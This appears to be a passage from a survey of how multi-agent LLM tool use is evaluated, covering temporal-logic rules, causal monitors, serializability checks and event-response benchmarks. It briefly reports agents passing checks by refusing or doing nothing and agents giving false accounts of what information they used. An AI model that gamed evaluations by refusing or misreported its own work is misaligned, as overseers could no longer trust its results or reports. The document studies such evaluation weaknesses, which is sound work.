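*Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (Hwang, Xuan and Kim, 2026) used ToolSandbox to test memories that suggest an agent's next tool. The better of two memories significantly improved the scores of two of nine open-weight models. For one of those models, an instruction to keep trying tools before giving up worked about as well (0.594, against 0.603 with the memory and 0.545 with neither). Persistence improves milestone scores partly because extra calls carry no penalty.

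Other researchers have reduced the work of writing milestones or adapted them to teams. *MineExplorer* (2026) uses a language model to design Minecraft scenarios along with a dependency graph and milestones. *MultiAgentBench* (2025) uses deliberately broad milestones for a team of agents, and a language model monitors the run and decides when the team has reached each one. Broad milestones allow for results that nobody described exactly, but the score depends on the model's judgment. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of communication between agents, scores single steps against the milestones that are currently due. If a weather lookup is due, reading the user's messages counts as a miss, even if it is a sensible step.

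*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao et al., 2026) requires the agent to have established certain facts before it acts. For example, before refunding a duplicate charge, an agent must have confirmed, from its instructions or a tool result, that this charge is a duplicate and eligible for a refund. Reading the same amount on a different charge doesn't count. A run fails if the agent skips the check, even if the customer was eligible. Gaia2 would overlook this mistake because of how it treats read actions. If a task has several actions, the evaluator in *From Evidence to Action* accepts any order that respects their dependencies.

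An agent can avoid every minefield (an event that must not happen) by doing nothing. In ToolSandbox, Mistral 7B scored 76.8 on tasks that were impossible to complete but 29.8 overall. Lin and colleagues' benchmark closes this loophole with 175 cases in which the right decision is not to act. The agent passes only if it has done the investigation that justifies stopping. The best of ten configurations passed 72.6% of these cases.

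### "Always", "eventually" and "until"

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a precise language for rules about sequences of events. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls temporal logic the dominant specification language for verifying LLM agents. An LTL formula is true or false at each position in a run, and the run satisfies the formula if it is true at the first position. Three operators do most of the work:

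- "Always": $\mathsf{G}\,\varphi$ is true if $\varphi$ is true now and at every later position.
- "Eventually": $\mathsf{F}\,\varphi$ is true if $\varphi$ is true now or at some later position.
- "Until": $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ is true if $\psi$ is true now or later, and $\varphi$ is true at every position before that.

For example, $\mathsf{G}(\neg\text{auth} \rightarrow \neg\text{access})$ forbids access to data whenever the agent isn't authenticated. The symbol $\neg$ means "not".

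The trip's main rule is "no itinerary until the flight is booked, and none until the hotel is booked". Ordinary "until" would also require both bookings to happen eventually, so a run would fail if every hotel was full and O correctly sent no itinerary. Weak until, written $\mathsf{W}$, drops that demand. The rule becomes

$$(\neg s \;\mathsf{W}\; f_2) \;\wedge\; (\neg s \;\mathsf{W}\; h_2).$$

In run 1, `d h1 f1 h2 f2 s`, the bookings are at positions 4 and 5 and the itinerary is at position 6, so both halves are true. In run 2, `d f1 h1 h2 s f2`, the itinerary is at position 5. The hotel half is true, since H booked at position 4, but the flight half is false. A few more rules complete the reference:

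| Rule | Formula | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No itinerary until the flight is booked | ¬s W f2 | pass | fail | pass |
| No itinerary until the hotel is booked | ¬s W h2 | pass | pass | pass |
| The customer eventually gets an itinerary | F s | pass | pass | pass |
| Spending never exceeds 1,000 euros | G (spent ≤ 1,000) | no budget | no budget | fail |

The budget rule needs a log that records how much the agents have spent. If the log has only the actions, LTL can still express a choice of orders, which a dependency graph can't:

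$$(\neg h_1 \;\mathsf{W}\; f_2) \;\vee\; (\neg f_1 \;\mathsf{W}\; h_2).$$

This means H doesn't search until F has booked, or F doesn't search until H has booked. Run 3 violates both conditions, and each of the two safe orders satisfies one. However, the rule also rejects overlapping runs in which F and H happen to stay within the budget, so the rule about spending is better when the data it needs exist.

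The until rules can also miss a failure. In run 4, the hotel loses the room after H has booked it. The booking has already satisfied the hotel rule, so O could send the outdated itinerary and still pass.

### AgentLTL

*AgentLTL* presents a language for writing rules about tool calls. The language is based on a version of linear temporal logic (LTL) that can refer to values, so a rule can require an agent to process every number in a list. A procedure is a set of weighted rules, and the compliance score is the weight of the satisfied rules divided by the total weight.

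Each event in a run is a record

$$c_i = (n_i, a_i, r_i, i),$$

with the tool's name, its arguments, its result and its position. The positions put all calls in a single order, and no field identifies the agent. This matters for the trip if both subagents use a tool called `book`. AgentLTL's ready-made rule Before(book, send) compares only the first use of each tool. In run 2, H's booking precedes the itinerary, so the run passes even though F's booking comes too late. The developer has to require that the second use of `book` comes before `send`, or give the subagents differently named tools.

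The benchmark has 12 types of procedure with loops, branches and lists. In one, the agent fetches a list of numbers, sends the even ones to one tool and the odd ones to another, and adds up the results. The tools do simple arithmetic and have neutral names such as `tool_a`, so an agent can't guess the procedure from them. A program carries out each procedure to produce a correct run of 2 to 50 calls, then derives the rules from it. Seven models each made 360 attempts without any enforcement. The results for four of them show how far answers and procedures can diverge:

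| Model | Correct answers | Checks of overall order passed | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | 98.9% | 62.2% | 0.909 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94.4% | 15.3% | 0.735 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 82.8% | 45.0% | 0.831 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 43.3% | 68.6% | 0.874 |

Assuming each run had one check of its overall order, at least 79% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's runs and at least 37% of Qwen3.5 397B's runs reached the correct answer in the wrong order. Qwen3-Next 80B often followed the procedure but reached a wrong answer.

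These figures probably overstate how many procedures were broken. The rule for overall order requires the complete sequence of tools from one correct run. An agent processing a list can break this rule by handling an odd number before an even one, even though the items don't depend on each other. *AgentLTL* also attributes many ordering failures to agents putting sequential calls into one parallel step, which is harmless if the calls are independent. Rules derived mechanically from a single run can thus impose a fixed sequence again.

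When software enforced the rules by blocking a violating call and warning the agent, compliance rose for five of the seven models, but accuracy fell for five. DeepSeek V4 Pro's compliance rose from 0.735 to 0.823, while its accuracy fell from 94.4% to 71.1%. Software can also enforce only those rules that an agent can definitely break before the run ends. O breaks "no itinerary until the flight is booked" as soon as it sends an itinerary before the booking, but it can't break "eventually send an itinerary" until the run ends.

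Another experiment asked models where functions and classes were defined in 16 Python repositories. The rule required every file and name in the answer to appear in something the agent had read. With the default prompt, Qwen3.5 397B answered about half the questions correctly, but none of those answers satisfied the rule. This is partly because the rule was strict. It didn't count a file path that the agent had seen in a directory listing unless the agent also opened the file.

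The rule also passed runs that it should have failed. An agent that refuses to answer names no files, so it passes automatically. With a stricter prompt, 91.7% of Qwen3.5 397B's passing runs were refusals. An agent could also open the wrong file, name it as the answer and pass. An LLM judge that saw the whole run accepted 6.4% of answers as supported, compared with 20.9% for the rule. The two agreed on 77.6% of runs, but mostly because both rejected most answers, and their agreement beyond chance was close to zero (Cohen's κ of 0.09).

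### What the orchestrator could have known

All these rules need a single list of events, but a merged log doesn't show what each agent knew. If O sends the itinerary without waiting for H's report and H happens to have booked in time, as in `d f1 h1 f2 h2 s`, both until rules are true and O's mistake goes unnoticed.

O can also appear at fault in the log when it isn't. Suppose a rule forbids sending an itinerary that includes a cancelled booking. If the hotel cancels the room and O sends the itinerary before H's message about the cancellation arrives, O breaks the rule even though it could not have detected the cancellation.

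Causal Past Logic (CPL), by Bollig, evaluates a rule at one agent's event and uses only events that could have influenced it. The most important additions to ordinary logic are these:

- $@B(\varphi)$ is true if $\varphi$ is true at the latest event of agent $B$ that is visible from the current event, meaning that a chain of messages leads from one to the other. If no event of $B$ is visible, it is false.
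- $@B.x$ is the value of the variable $x$ at that same event.
- $\varphi\,\mathsf{S}\,\psi$ ("since") is true if $\psi$ was true at some event of the same agent, now or earlier, and $\varphi$ has been true at all its events after that.

If F and H each keep a status, O's rule for sending the itinerary can be

$$@F(\text{status} \neq \text{cancelled} \;\mathsf{S}\; \text{status} = \text{booked}) \;\wedge\; @H(\text{status} \neq \text{cancelled} \;\mathsf{S}\; \text{status} = \text{booked}).$$

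In words, as far as O can know, both bookings exist and nobody has cancelled them since. This also closes the gap in run 4, where O has heard about the lost room before it sends the itinerary. A condition such as $@H.\text{dates} = \text{dates}$ would stop an old booking from counting after the customer changes the dates. Bollig uses a similar condition in a code-review workflow, so that a test result for one version of a patch can't justify merging a different version.

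The table compares this rule with the same rule applied to the merged log.

| Situation | Merged log | CPL |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | pass | pass |
| Run 2 | fail | fail |
| O doesn't wait for H, which happens to book in time | pass | fail |
| News of a cancellation is still on its way to O | fail | pass |

In the last situation, the customer still gets a wrong itinerary. CPL checks only whether O's decision was justified when O made it. Event Response Contracts cover what O should do once the news arrives.

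#### How the monitor works

Each agent keeps a vector clock and a table with a row for every agent. A row records which parts of the rules were true at that agent's latest visible event, along with any variables the rules refer to. The monitor updates them as follows:

1. When an agent receives a message, it compares the attached vector clock with its own. If the message has a higher count for some agent, the receiver copies that agent's row and count from the message.
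2. At every event, the agent adds 1 to its own count and updates its own data.
3. It works out which parts of the rules are true at the new event and stores the results in its own row.
4. When it sends a message, it attaches its clock and table.

For the trip, H's row shows a valid booking once H has booked, and O receives that row with H's report. Until the report arrives, O has no row for H and the rule is false. A delayed message can't replace newer information because its counts are lower.

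The monitor doesn't need to store past events either, only whether $\varphi\,\mathsf{S}\,\psi$ was true at the agent's previous event. The formula is true now if $\psi$ is true now, or if $\varphi$ is true now and the formula was true at that previous event.

#### What Bollig proved and measured

Bollig proved that at every event in every run, the monitor computes the truth value that the definitions of CPL assign to the rule. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the argument for an idealized version of the monitor. The Lean proof doesn't cover the Python code that developers would run, and no proof can guarantee that an agent's status is accurate. If H reports a booking that it never made, the rule passes. The rule also passes if O receives both confirmations but writes the wrong hotel into the itinerary, because it checks only what O had received.

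The monitor's overhead grows with the size of the rules. With eight agents, 128 conditions and 128 variables, the monitor took about 3 milliseconds per message and added 58 KB to each message. A call to a language model still takes far longer than that.

Bollig also had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write two small workflows from plain-English descriptions, three times each. All six final versions worked. In one attempt, the model first applied "since" to the wrong agent's history, then found the mistake with its own tests. These results are encouraging, but the test covered only two simple rules. The paper doesn't apply CPL to a labelled set of real runs, so it doesn't estimate how often a merged log leads to the wrong verdict in practice.

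### What rules miss

Rules allow the most variation of the references discussed so far. If the trip's rules require "confirmed transport" instead of a flight booking, a train satisfies them, and O can use two subagents or none. ForestBench would need another reference run for each of these variations.

That tolerance depends on rules that fit the task. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded tool calls and checked them against temporal rules. According to *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), their generic rules raised an alarm on 29.3% of harmless runs. A developer who gets that many false alarms will probably start ignoring them.

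A run can also satisfy every rule and still waste a lot of work. H breaks none of the trip's rules by searching for hotels forty times before booking. *Beyond Task Success: A Tool-Use Agent Efficiency Benchmark* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares two successful runs of the same task. Two of GPT-6.1 Sol's three steps produced new evidence, but only two of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fifteen did. The benchmark measures this with a graph of the facts and results that a solution may need. A call gets credit if it is the first to establish one of them or prepares for a call that does. The graph accepts different tools and orders, but specifying it takes far more detail than writing a few rules. For 191 tasks, people identified 11,846 facts and results. Reporting the number of calls next to the verdict takes no extra effort and would reveal the forty searches, but not which of them were useful.

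The more serious limit is that rules catch only the failures someone anticipated. The budget rule catches run 3 because its author knew that F and H shared a budget of at most 1,000 euros. If F and H also shared the customer's loyalty points and each planned to spend the same points on an upgrade, the run would pass unless there was a rule about points.

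## Conflicts between agents over shared state

Agents conflict over a budget or loyalty points when each reads the same information and then acts without allowing for the other. An evaluator can test for this without a separate rule for each resource by checking whether the agents could have produced the same run by taking turns.

### The cycle in run 3

In run 3, each agent acts reasonably and every dependency in the trip's dependency graph is satisfied, but H and F both see the full balance of 1,000 euros before H spends 600 and F spends 500. This could not happen if they took turns, because the second agent would see only what the first had left.

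A program can apply this argument automatically by using a precedence graph. The graph's nodes are agents, and it has an arrow from one agent to another if an action of the first comes before a conflicting action of the second. Two actions conflict if different agents perform them on the same data and at least one is a write. If $b$ is the balance, $r$ a read and $w$ a write, the relevant part of run 3 is $r_H[b]\; r_F[b]\; w_H[b]\; w_F[b]$.

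| Earlier action | Later action | Arrow |
|---|---|---|
| H reads the balance | F changes it | H → F |
| F reads the balance | H changes it | F → H |
| H changes the balance | F changes it | H → F |

The arrows between F and H point both ways, so the graph has a cycle. A program computes the graph from the log, so nobody has to draw it in advance.

### The exact test

The theory of these conflicts comes from databases, where many users change the same records at once. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) defines a transaction as a group of actions that takes the data from one consistent state to another. For agents, a transaction can be one agent's work on its task. A serial history executes the transactions one at a time. A history is serializable if it has the same transactions and precedence graph as some serial history.

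A history is serializable in this sense exactly when its precedence graph has no cycle. *The Serializability Theorem*, a University of Washington course slide, proves both directions. If the graph has no cycle, the transactions can be sorted so that every arrow points forward. Executing them in that order keeps all conflicting actions in their original order, so the serial history is equivalent to the original. Conversely, if an equivalent serial history exists, every arrow points forward in it, so the graph has no cycle, since a cycle would put some transaction before itself.

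Lyu and colleagues use a broader definition for agents, with two conditions. Each agent must see what it would have seen at its place in some serial order, and the final state must be the one that this order would have produced. An acyclic precedence graph is sufficient for both conditions, but not necessary.

Checking only the final state is a weaker test than checking the graph for cycles. Suppose the flight costs 300 euros instead of 500, and the bank subtracts each payment from the current balance. The customer can afford both purchases in either order and ends up with 100 euros, as in a serial run. The graph still has a cycle, because in any serial run the second agent would have read a lower balance.

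The result also depends on what counts as a transaction. If O's entire job is one transaction and messages count as shared data, O and F form a cycle even when both behave correctly, because O writes the request that F reads and later reads the report that F writes. Lyu and colleagues limit their definition to peers, which excludes a parent and its subagents. For the trip, an evaluator can treat F's task and H's task as one transaction each and split O's work into two, the delegation and the itinerary. Making every action its own transaction is the opposite mistake, because every run is then serial and the test can't detect any conflicts.

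### Lost updates, write skew, phantoms and stale reads

The common ways runs fail this test have names in the database field, which help with diagnosis. In a lost update, two agents read the same value and the second to write erases the first one's change. Run 3 is a lost update if each agent writes back the balance it read minus its own payment. H writes 400, then F writes 500. The account shows 500 euros left after 1,100 euros of spending, so a budget rule that relied on this balance would pass the run.

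Write skew is harder to spot because the agents change different data. *A Critique of Snapshot Isolation* (2024) gives the pattern $r_1[x]\; r_1[y]\; r_2[x]\; r_2[y]\; w_1[x]\; w_2[y]$. Suppose F and H record their spending in separate files, and each reads both files before booking. Both files show zero, so each agent books as if it had 1,000 euros, and they overspend as before. The conflict can therefore occur even when each agent writes only to its own file.

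A phantom involves something that didn't exist when an agent looked. The Kubernetes failure that Lyu and colleagues measured is an example. The repair agent listed the deployments to fix before the other agent created its faulty copy, and the other agent read the faulty version before the repair, so the dependencies between them form a cycle. The repair agent saw the copy in its final check but judged it outside its task. The fault would not have triggered an alarm until the copy received live traffic.

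A stale read occurs when an agent reads a value that another agent changes before the first acts on it. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two coding agents. Agent A reads a file of utility functions and writes a program that calls one of them, while agent B renames that function. A's program no longer works, although each agent did its own job correctly.

Whether the precedence graph shows this conflict depends on what B read. If B searched for programs that use the function and A wrote one afterwards, the graph has a cycle. If B never searched, the run is equivalent to one in which A finished first and B then broke A's program, so the evaluator should attribute the failure to B's carelessness rather than to the interleaving.

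Checking for named anomalies can't replace checking the graph. Berenson and colleagues showed that a history can avoid all three anomalies listed in the SQL-92 standard and still not be serializable.

### "Equivalent to some serial run" as the reference

This test uses any serial run of the same agents as the reference, so nobody has to prescribe an order. If the trip has no shared budget, F and H have no conflicting actions and all six valid orders pass. With a shared budget, the test passes only the two orders in which one agent finishes before the other starts. A developer has to know about the budget to write a temporal rule for these two orders, but not to use the precedence graph, as long as the log records which agents read and changed the budget.

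The evaluator can look for a cycle instead of listing every serial order (720 for six agents). The search takes time proportional to the total number of agents and arrows.

If the log lacks the detail needed to build a graph, an evaluator can compare outcomes instead. Lyu and colleagues wrote two sets of conditions by hand, one describing the result of running agent 1 before agent 2 and the other describing the result of the reverse order. A run fails if it satisfies neither set. Checking conditions is more practical than requiring an exact match with a serial result, because a language model may make different choices each time it does the task, such as picking a different hotel. But someone has to write the conditions for every task, and they can miss damage that leaves no trace in the final state.

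### How often agents conflict

Lyu and colleagues took five office tasks from the WorkBench benchmark and five cluster-management tasks from AIOpsLab, and paired each with a second task designed to conflict with it. They ran each of the ten pairs ten times with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Agents working without coordination passed only 13% of the trials. Because the researchers chose the pairs for their conflicts, the result doesn't estimate how often agents collide in ordinary use, but it does show that competent agents can't be relied on to avoid conflicts they can't see.

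Locking shared data, or restarting an agent after a conflict, eliminated most of the errors but lost nearly all the time saved by working in parallel. CoAgent, the researchers' own system, notifies an agent when something it has read changes and lets it repair its work. Its correctness was within 5% of that of serial execution, and it ran 1.4 times as fast.

In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026) looked for conflicts in workloads closer to common practice. The study ran GPT-4o agents in six scenarios based on example projects for the agent frameworks LangGraph and AutoGen. In the one scenario where agents shared a writable workspace, 90 of 100 sessions had an agent act on a value that had changed since the agent read it. This happened in none of the 500 sessions across the other five scenarios, where no agent could change what another had read.

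Khan also reproduced lost updates in real software. In Letta, which lets agents share memory, four agents each tried to add one step to a common plan in each of six rounds, and 18 of the 24 additions disappeared. In ByteDance's agent application deer-flow, a user's to-do list vanished at the end of a run because a later component overwrote it with an empty value.

Yang and colleagues argue more broadly that many failures usually blamed on poor communication or coordination are really concurrency problems, made worse by the seconds or minutes a model spends on inference between reading something and acting on it. Their argument about this delay is convincing, but their evidence that concurrency causes many of these failures is weaker because it mostly reinterprets other researchers' categories. For example, the MAST study of failed multi-agent runs attributed 36.9% of failures to misalignment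 between agents, and Yang and colleagues trace these to stale reads and inconsistent state.

Khan converted 600 of the 1,242 public MAST traces into reads and writes and found no agent that acted on an outdated value. The remaining traces could contain such cases, but most agents in the collection talk to each other instead of editing the same data. The collection may therefore be weak evidence about current products whose subagents share a file system.

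Better estimates require tests designed for the purpose. Yang and colleagues point out that a system with a 70% success rate may be losing another 20% to stale reads, and no current benchmark would reveal it. They recommend varying how much the agents compete for the same resources. For the trip, a developer could run the same requests with separate budgets for F and H, then with a shared one, to see how much sharing lowers the success rate.

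### What the verified detectors prove

Khan's detectors look for four anomalies. In "stale generation", agent $i$ reads an item, another agent $j$ writes a different value to it, and $i$ then commits its own result:

$$\text{read}_i < \text{write}_j < \text{write}_i.$$

A "phantom tool" occurs when an agent plans to use a tool that disappears before the call. A "causal cascade" occurs when an agent's result remains even though it relied on work that the system later undid. "Tool-effect reordering" occurs when an agent's calls take effect in a different order from the one in which it issued them.

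Khan used Verus, a tool for proving that programs meet their specifications, to show that the detector for each anomaly is sound and complete, meaning it raises an alarm exactly when the log satisfies the formal condition. For causal cascades, this holds only for a looser condition that also covers harmless reads of initial values. Few evaluators come with any proof, so this is a real advance, but a proof about the condition can't show that the condition identifies actual mistakes.

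The check for stale generation is stricter than serializability. In Khan's example, a flight agent reads a travel date of 14 June, the customer changes it to 21 June, and the agent then books a flight for the 14th. The detector flags this run even though it is serializable. The precedence graph has only one arrow, from the flight agent to the date change, so the run is equivalent to one in which the customer changed the date after the booking. A serial run could therefore also have left the customer with the wrong flight. To catch such cases, an evaluator needs the stricter detector or a rule about what agents must do when a date changes.

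### Reads that the log misses

All these tests require a log of reads. In run 3, the two payments alone give only one arrow and no cycle, so a verifier that ignores reads, such as Gaia2's, can't detect the conflict.

Complete logs of reads are hard to get. Khan's earlier *S-Bus* (2026) uses each agent's web requests to a shared store to reconstruct what the agent has read. On the main workload, requests made within a step covered only 26.1% of the shared items that agents referred to in that step, apparently because agents often relied on text they had fetched before. Counting everything an agent had fetched during the session raised coverage to 99.8% of the references that agents reported. But these reports were unreliable, so logging reads at the tool is much safer than asking agents what they used. A language model judged 32% of the claimed uses to be false, and a human annotator judged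 49% to be false.

An agent's decision can depend on information outside the shared data. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that checks a supplier's certificate, which the issuer then revokes while the agent is still working. The database detects no conflict and accepts the order. The remedy is to log the certificate's status, the spending policy and the manager's approval as reads by the agent, and any change to them as a write.

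Reads missing from the log can only remove arrows from the graph, so they can make an evaluator miss a conflict but not report a false one. Finding a cycle is therefore stronger evidence of a conflict than finding no cycle is of its absence.

The log must also record when each action took effect, and a transcript may get this wrong. Khan tested LangGraph's standard component for executing tool calls, which runs all the calls in one message at the same time. GPT-4o mini put steps that depended on each other into one message in all 30 trials, and in 22 they took effect out of order. One trial switched on live traffic before the database existed. The transcript always listed the results in the intended order, so a check for an exact match with the correct sequence would have passed. Khan simulated the delays, so the rate of out-of-order execution means little, but the mismatch between transcript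 and execution comes from how the component works. Evaluators should take the order from the tools rather than the transcript.

### Overlaps that do no harm

Agents read far more than they use, so many of the conflicts in a log don't matter. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, one agent reads a project's instruction file and another then adds a line of log text to it, which changes nothing the first agent relied on.

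*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* measured this problem for checks that run just before a write. In 1,600 scripted cases with a harmless change, a check that blocks the write if the record has a new version blocked 80%. A check of the conditions that make the action safe, such as whether an approval still stands, blocked none, but it missed all five extra hazards that its conditions didn't cover. Hand-written rules have the same weakness. The 80% figure depends on the mix of cases the researchers chose. It would probably be lower for a precedence graph, which reports a conflict only when there is a cycle, not whenever a record changes.

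More precise logging removes some false alarms. If the log records which function or field an agent read, not just which file, a change elsewhere in the file doesn't create an arrow.

An evaluator can test whether an outdated value affected an agent's decision by asking the agent again with the current value. Khan did this for cases that the detector had flagged. An agent that reviewed a shared document changed its decision in all 43 cases, an engineer agent that also had other information did so in 18 of 33, and an editor agent that wrote its text independently did so in none of 100. The editor's result suggests that random variation between answers wasn't the main cause of the other agents' changes. In the workload with the editor and the reviewer, the outdated value changed the decision in only 30% of the flagged cases. A cycle is therefore better treated as a reason to examine a run than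 as an automatic failure, except where the data involve money or something equally sensitive.

### Contradictions and bad plans

Suppose agent F writes in one file that the customer lands at noon, and agent H writes in another that the customer arrives at midnight. If neither agent reads the other's file, their reads and writes don't conflict, so the run passes a check for such conflicts. Making the agents take turns wouldn't have prevented the contradiction, because the second agent still wouldn't have read the first agent's file. To find such contradictions, an evaluator has to have a language model or a person compare what the files mean or, for code, run a test suite.

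Preventing lost updates can make contradictions more common. In Khan's *S-Bus* experiments, several agents wrote to one shared document. A language model judged all the results contradictory when the system kept every contribution, and 85.6% of them contradictory when later writes erased earlier ones, because less text remained that could conflict.

A serializable run can also follow a bad plan. In run 2, O looks for the bookings and sends the itinerary before F has booked. The precedence graph has an arrow from H to O's itinerary and another from the itinerary to F, but no cycle. The run is equivalent to a serial one in which H works first, then O sends the itinerary, and then F books the flight, but the customer needs a different order.

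The evaluator can fix this by adding an arrow for each ordering the task requires between agents and looking for cycles in the combined graph. The trip requires F to finish before the itinerary goes out, so the evaluator adds an arrow from F to the itinerary. In run 2, this arrow forms a cycle with the one from the itinerary to F, so the run fails. Run 3 fails because of its budget, and run 1 still passes.

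Agents can take turns and respect every dependency and still fail the customer. If the flight agent, F, goes first and spends 900 euros, the hotel agent, H, has only 100 left, which is too little for a room. Lyu and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that every agent can do its job in any serial order. Developers can't always assume this, so they still have to check the result.

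## Results that arrive while work continues

In run 4, every step is correct until H reports that the hotel has lost the room. O should then keep the flight, get another room and correct the draft before sending it. The references discussed so far handle this poorly. A dependency graph may reject the repair, and Causal Past Logic catches an outdated itinerary but doesn't specify what O should do instead.

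The right response also depends on what has already happened when the report reaches O:

| When O learns that the room is lost | What O should do |
|---|---|
| Before drafting the itinerary | get another room, then write the draft |
| After drafting, before sending | get another room and correct the draft |
| After sending | get another room and send a correction |
| After H has reported a replacement room | nothing, because the report is out of date |

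Arrival times differ on every run, so a developer can't know in advance which row will apply. A reference for asynchronous work therefore has to describe the right response to an event in a given situation.

### Timing failures in coding agents

The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude research agent using multiple AI agents* called asynchronous execution the next step for systems like Anthropic's 2025 research agent. Claude Code now runs subagents asynchronously by default. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,062 runs in which Codex, Claude Code or Kimi Code could create subagents, and labelled 804 coordination failures. In 20.6% of these failures, a subagent's work started, finished or reached the main agent at the wrong time. Most of these timing failures involved a subagent stopping before it finished its work, which happened in at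 most 12% of the runs.

In one run, Kimi Code's main agent gave 20 subagents parts of a program to write and waited for all of them to report. It assumed they had two hours, but the task's limit was 40 minutes. Two subagents reported in time, but the main agent never used their work because it was still waiting for the others. The program passed 92 of 440 tests. Codex delivers results one at a time, so its main agent can act on each one as it arrives, but it then has to decide what that result changes.

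These failures occurred with natural arrival times, so they are good evidence of what goes wrong in practice. They are less useful for comparing how two agents respond to the same report, because the report may reach each agent at a different point in the work.

*ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing these responses. Its main agent can run subagents in the background and receives a notification when one finishes. The score is the share of tasks completed multiplied by a measure of how well the agent chose its subagents' models, tools and files. It doesn't separately measure how the agent responds to each notification, so an agent that needlessly repeats finished work can still get full marks.

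### Controlled delivery in Async-RBench

To make responses comparable, Zeng and colleagues control when results arrive. Their benchmark Async-RBench, from October 2026, has 200 tasks adapted from five older benchmarks, including Gaia2 and SWE-bench. The main agent delegates parts of each task to subagents, which work at the same time in separate workspaces. A controller stands between them and the main agent:

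1. When a subagent submits a result, the controller checks its format and holds it.
2. The controller releases the result once certain conditions are true, for example that the main agent has received another result or that a particular file exists.
3. It adds at most one new result to each call to the main agent's model, then gives the agent between one and four responses, by default, before delivering the next.
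4. If the conditions don't become true within a maximum time, it releases the result anyway and logs this.

In run 4, the controller would hold H's bad news until O had received both confirmations and written the draft. O would get no hint about which work the news affects.

### The Event Response Contract

Each task has one target event, and a contract hidden from the agents describes the right response to it. The contract has five parts: what the main agent must change, what it must preserve, what it must avoid, what it must verify again, and what outcome it must reach. It doesn't prescribe a sequence of actions. This is a contract for run 4:

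| Part | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Change | Get another suitable room. Put it in the itinerary. |
| Preserve | Keep the existing flight booking. |
| Avoid | Don't send an itinerary with the lost room. Don't book a second flight. |
| Re-verify | Compare the corrected itinerary with both confirmations. |
| Outcome | The customer has one flight and one valid room. The latest itinerary matches them. |

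Each part gets a score from 0 to 1, which is a weighted average over its requirements. Let $P_i$ be the mean score of the first four parts for event $i$, leaving out any that don't apply, and let $Q_i$ be the outcome score. For a run with $n$ target events, the Dynamic Replanning Score (DRS) is

$$\text{DRS} = \frac{100}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P_i + Q_i}{2}.$$

The process score covers everything the main agent does from the event's delivery to the end of the run, and the outcome score covers the final state. With equal weights within each part, these are the scores for six ways of handling run 4:

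| What O does | Change | Preserve | Avoid | Re-verify | Outcome | DRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the room, corrects and checks the draft, sends it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Sends the old draft first, then does all of this | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 93.8 |
| Does everything except the check | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 87.5 |
| Does everything, but also cancels and rebooks the flight | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 81.3 |
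| Reads the news and sends the old draft anyway | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 18.8 |
| Sends the old draft and ends the run before the news arrives | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |

A pass-or-fail check of the final state would give the first four the same result, but the contract distinguishes them. A later repair doesn't erase the penalty for something the agent should have avoided.

However, the penalties are small. When all four process parts apply, each is worth only 12.5 points, so O loses fewer points for sending the customer a wrong itinerary and correcting it than for skipping a check. Even if the wrong itinerary carried all the weight within "avoid", the two penalties would only be equal. For prohibitions that matter more, such as paying twice, the developer should fail the whole run, as ToolSandbox does when an agent hits a minefield.

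In one example from the benchmark, GPT-5.6 Terra was writing a research proposal when a subagent reported that the plan also had to cover throughput and memory use. The model added both and kept the original goals, but never properly checked the revision. The contract listed nothing to avoid, so the process score was 2/3 and the DRS was 83.3.

### Does the score measure the response?

In a human audit of 405 randomly chosen runs, people agreed with the automatic decisions on 96.6% of the scored items. All the disagreements came from infrastructure failures, which Zeng and colleagues fixed before repeating the affected runs. The audit is good evidence that the software applies the contracts correctly, but weaker evidence that the contracts allow every good response. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed some good responses.

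They also compared three ways of continuing from the same state, using a high-scoring, a middling and a low-scoring agent:

| Continuation | DRS |
|---|---|
| Frozen: actions the model generated without seeing the new result | 3.7–16.1 |
| Free: the model sees the result and decides what to do | 19.2–39.7 |
| Reference: a program written for that event | 96.4–98.8 |

The difference between the frozen and free continuations shows that an agent gets most of its credit for using the new result. The frozen continuations still earn a little credit because an agent can preserve valid work by leaving it alone. The reference programs were written with knowledge of the requirements, so their scores show only that an agent could satisfy the contracts. Having skilled people handle the same events without seeing the contracts would be a harder test. If they also scored around 40, the contracts would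 probably be too narrow.

### What the nine agents got wrong

The nine agents in the main experiment scored between 19.2 (Gemini 3 Flash) and 45.1 (Claude Sonnet 5). Each attempted all 200 tasks (25 per scenario) three times.

| Scenario | What the main agent has to do | Mean DRS | Best DRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource stragglers | decide whether to wait for a late but critical result | 60.7 | 85.9 |
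| Scope and dependencies | extend its work when a result widens the task | 57.5 | 69.4 |
| Staleness and ordering | reject an old report that arrives after a newer one | 40.2 | 53.4 |
| Conflicting results | decide by evidence, not by order of arrival | 31.2 | 41.5 |
| Delayed authority | replace provisional data with authoritative data | 29.1 | 38.7 |
| Partial to complete | replace fragments with the complete result | 21.3 | 31.2 |
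| Subagent failure | recover the failed part and keep the rest | 12.2 | 35.8 |
| Duplication and replay | avoid repeating work when a report arrives twice | 8.6 | 18.5 |

The two lowest-scoring scenarios most emphasize leaving valid work alone. The scenarios use different tasks, and the averages include zeros for runs that ended before the event arrived, so the low scores are not enough to show that agents are bad at this.

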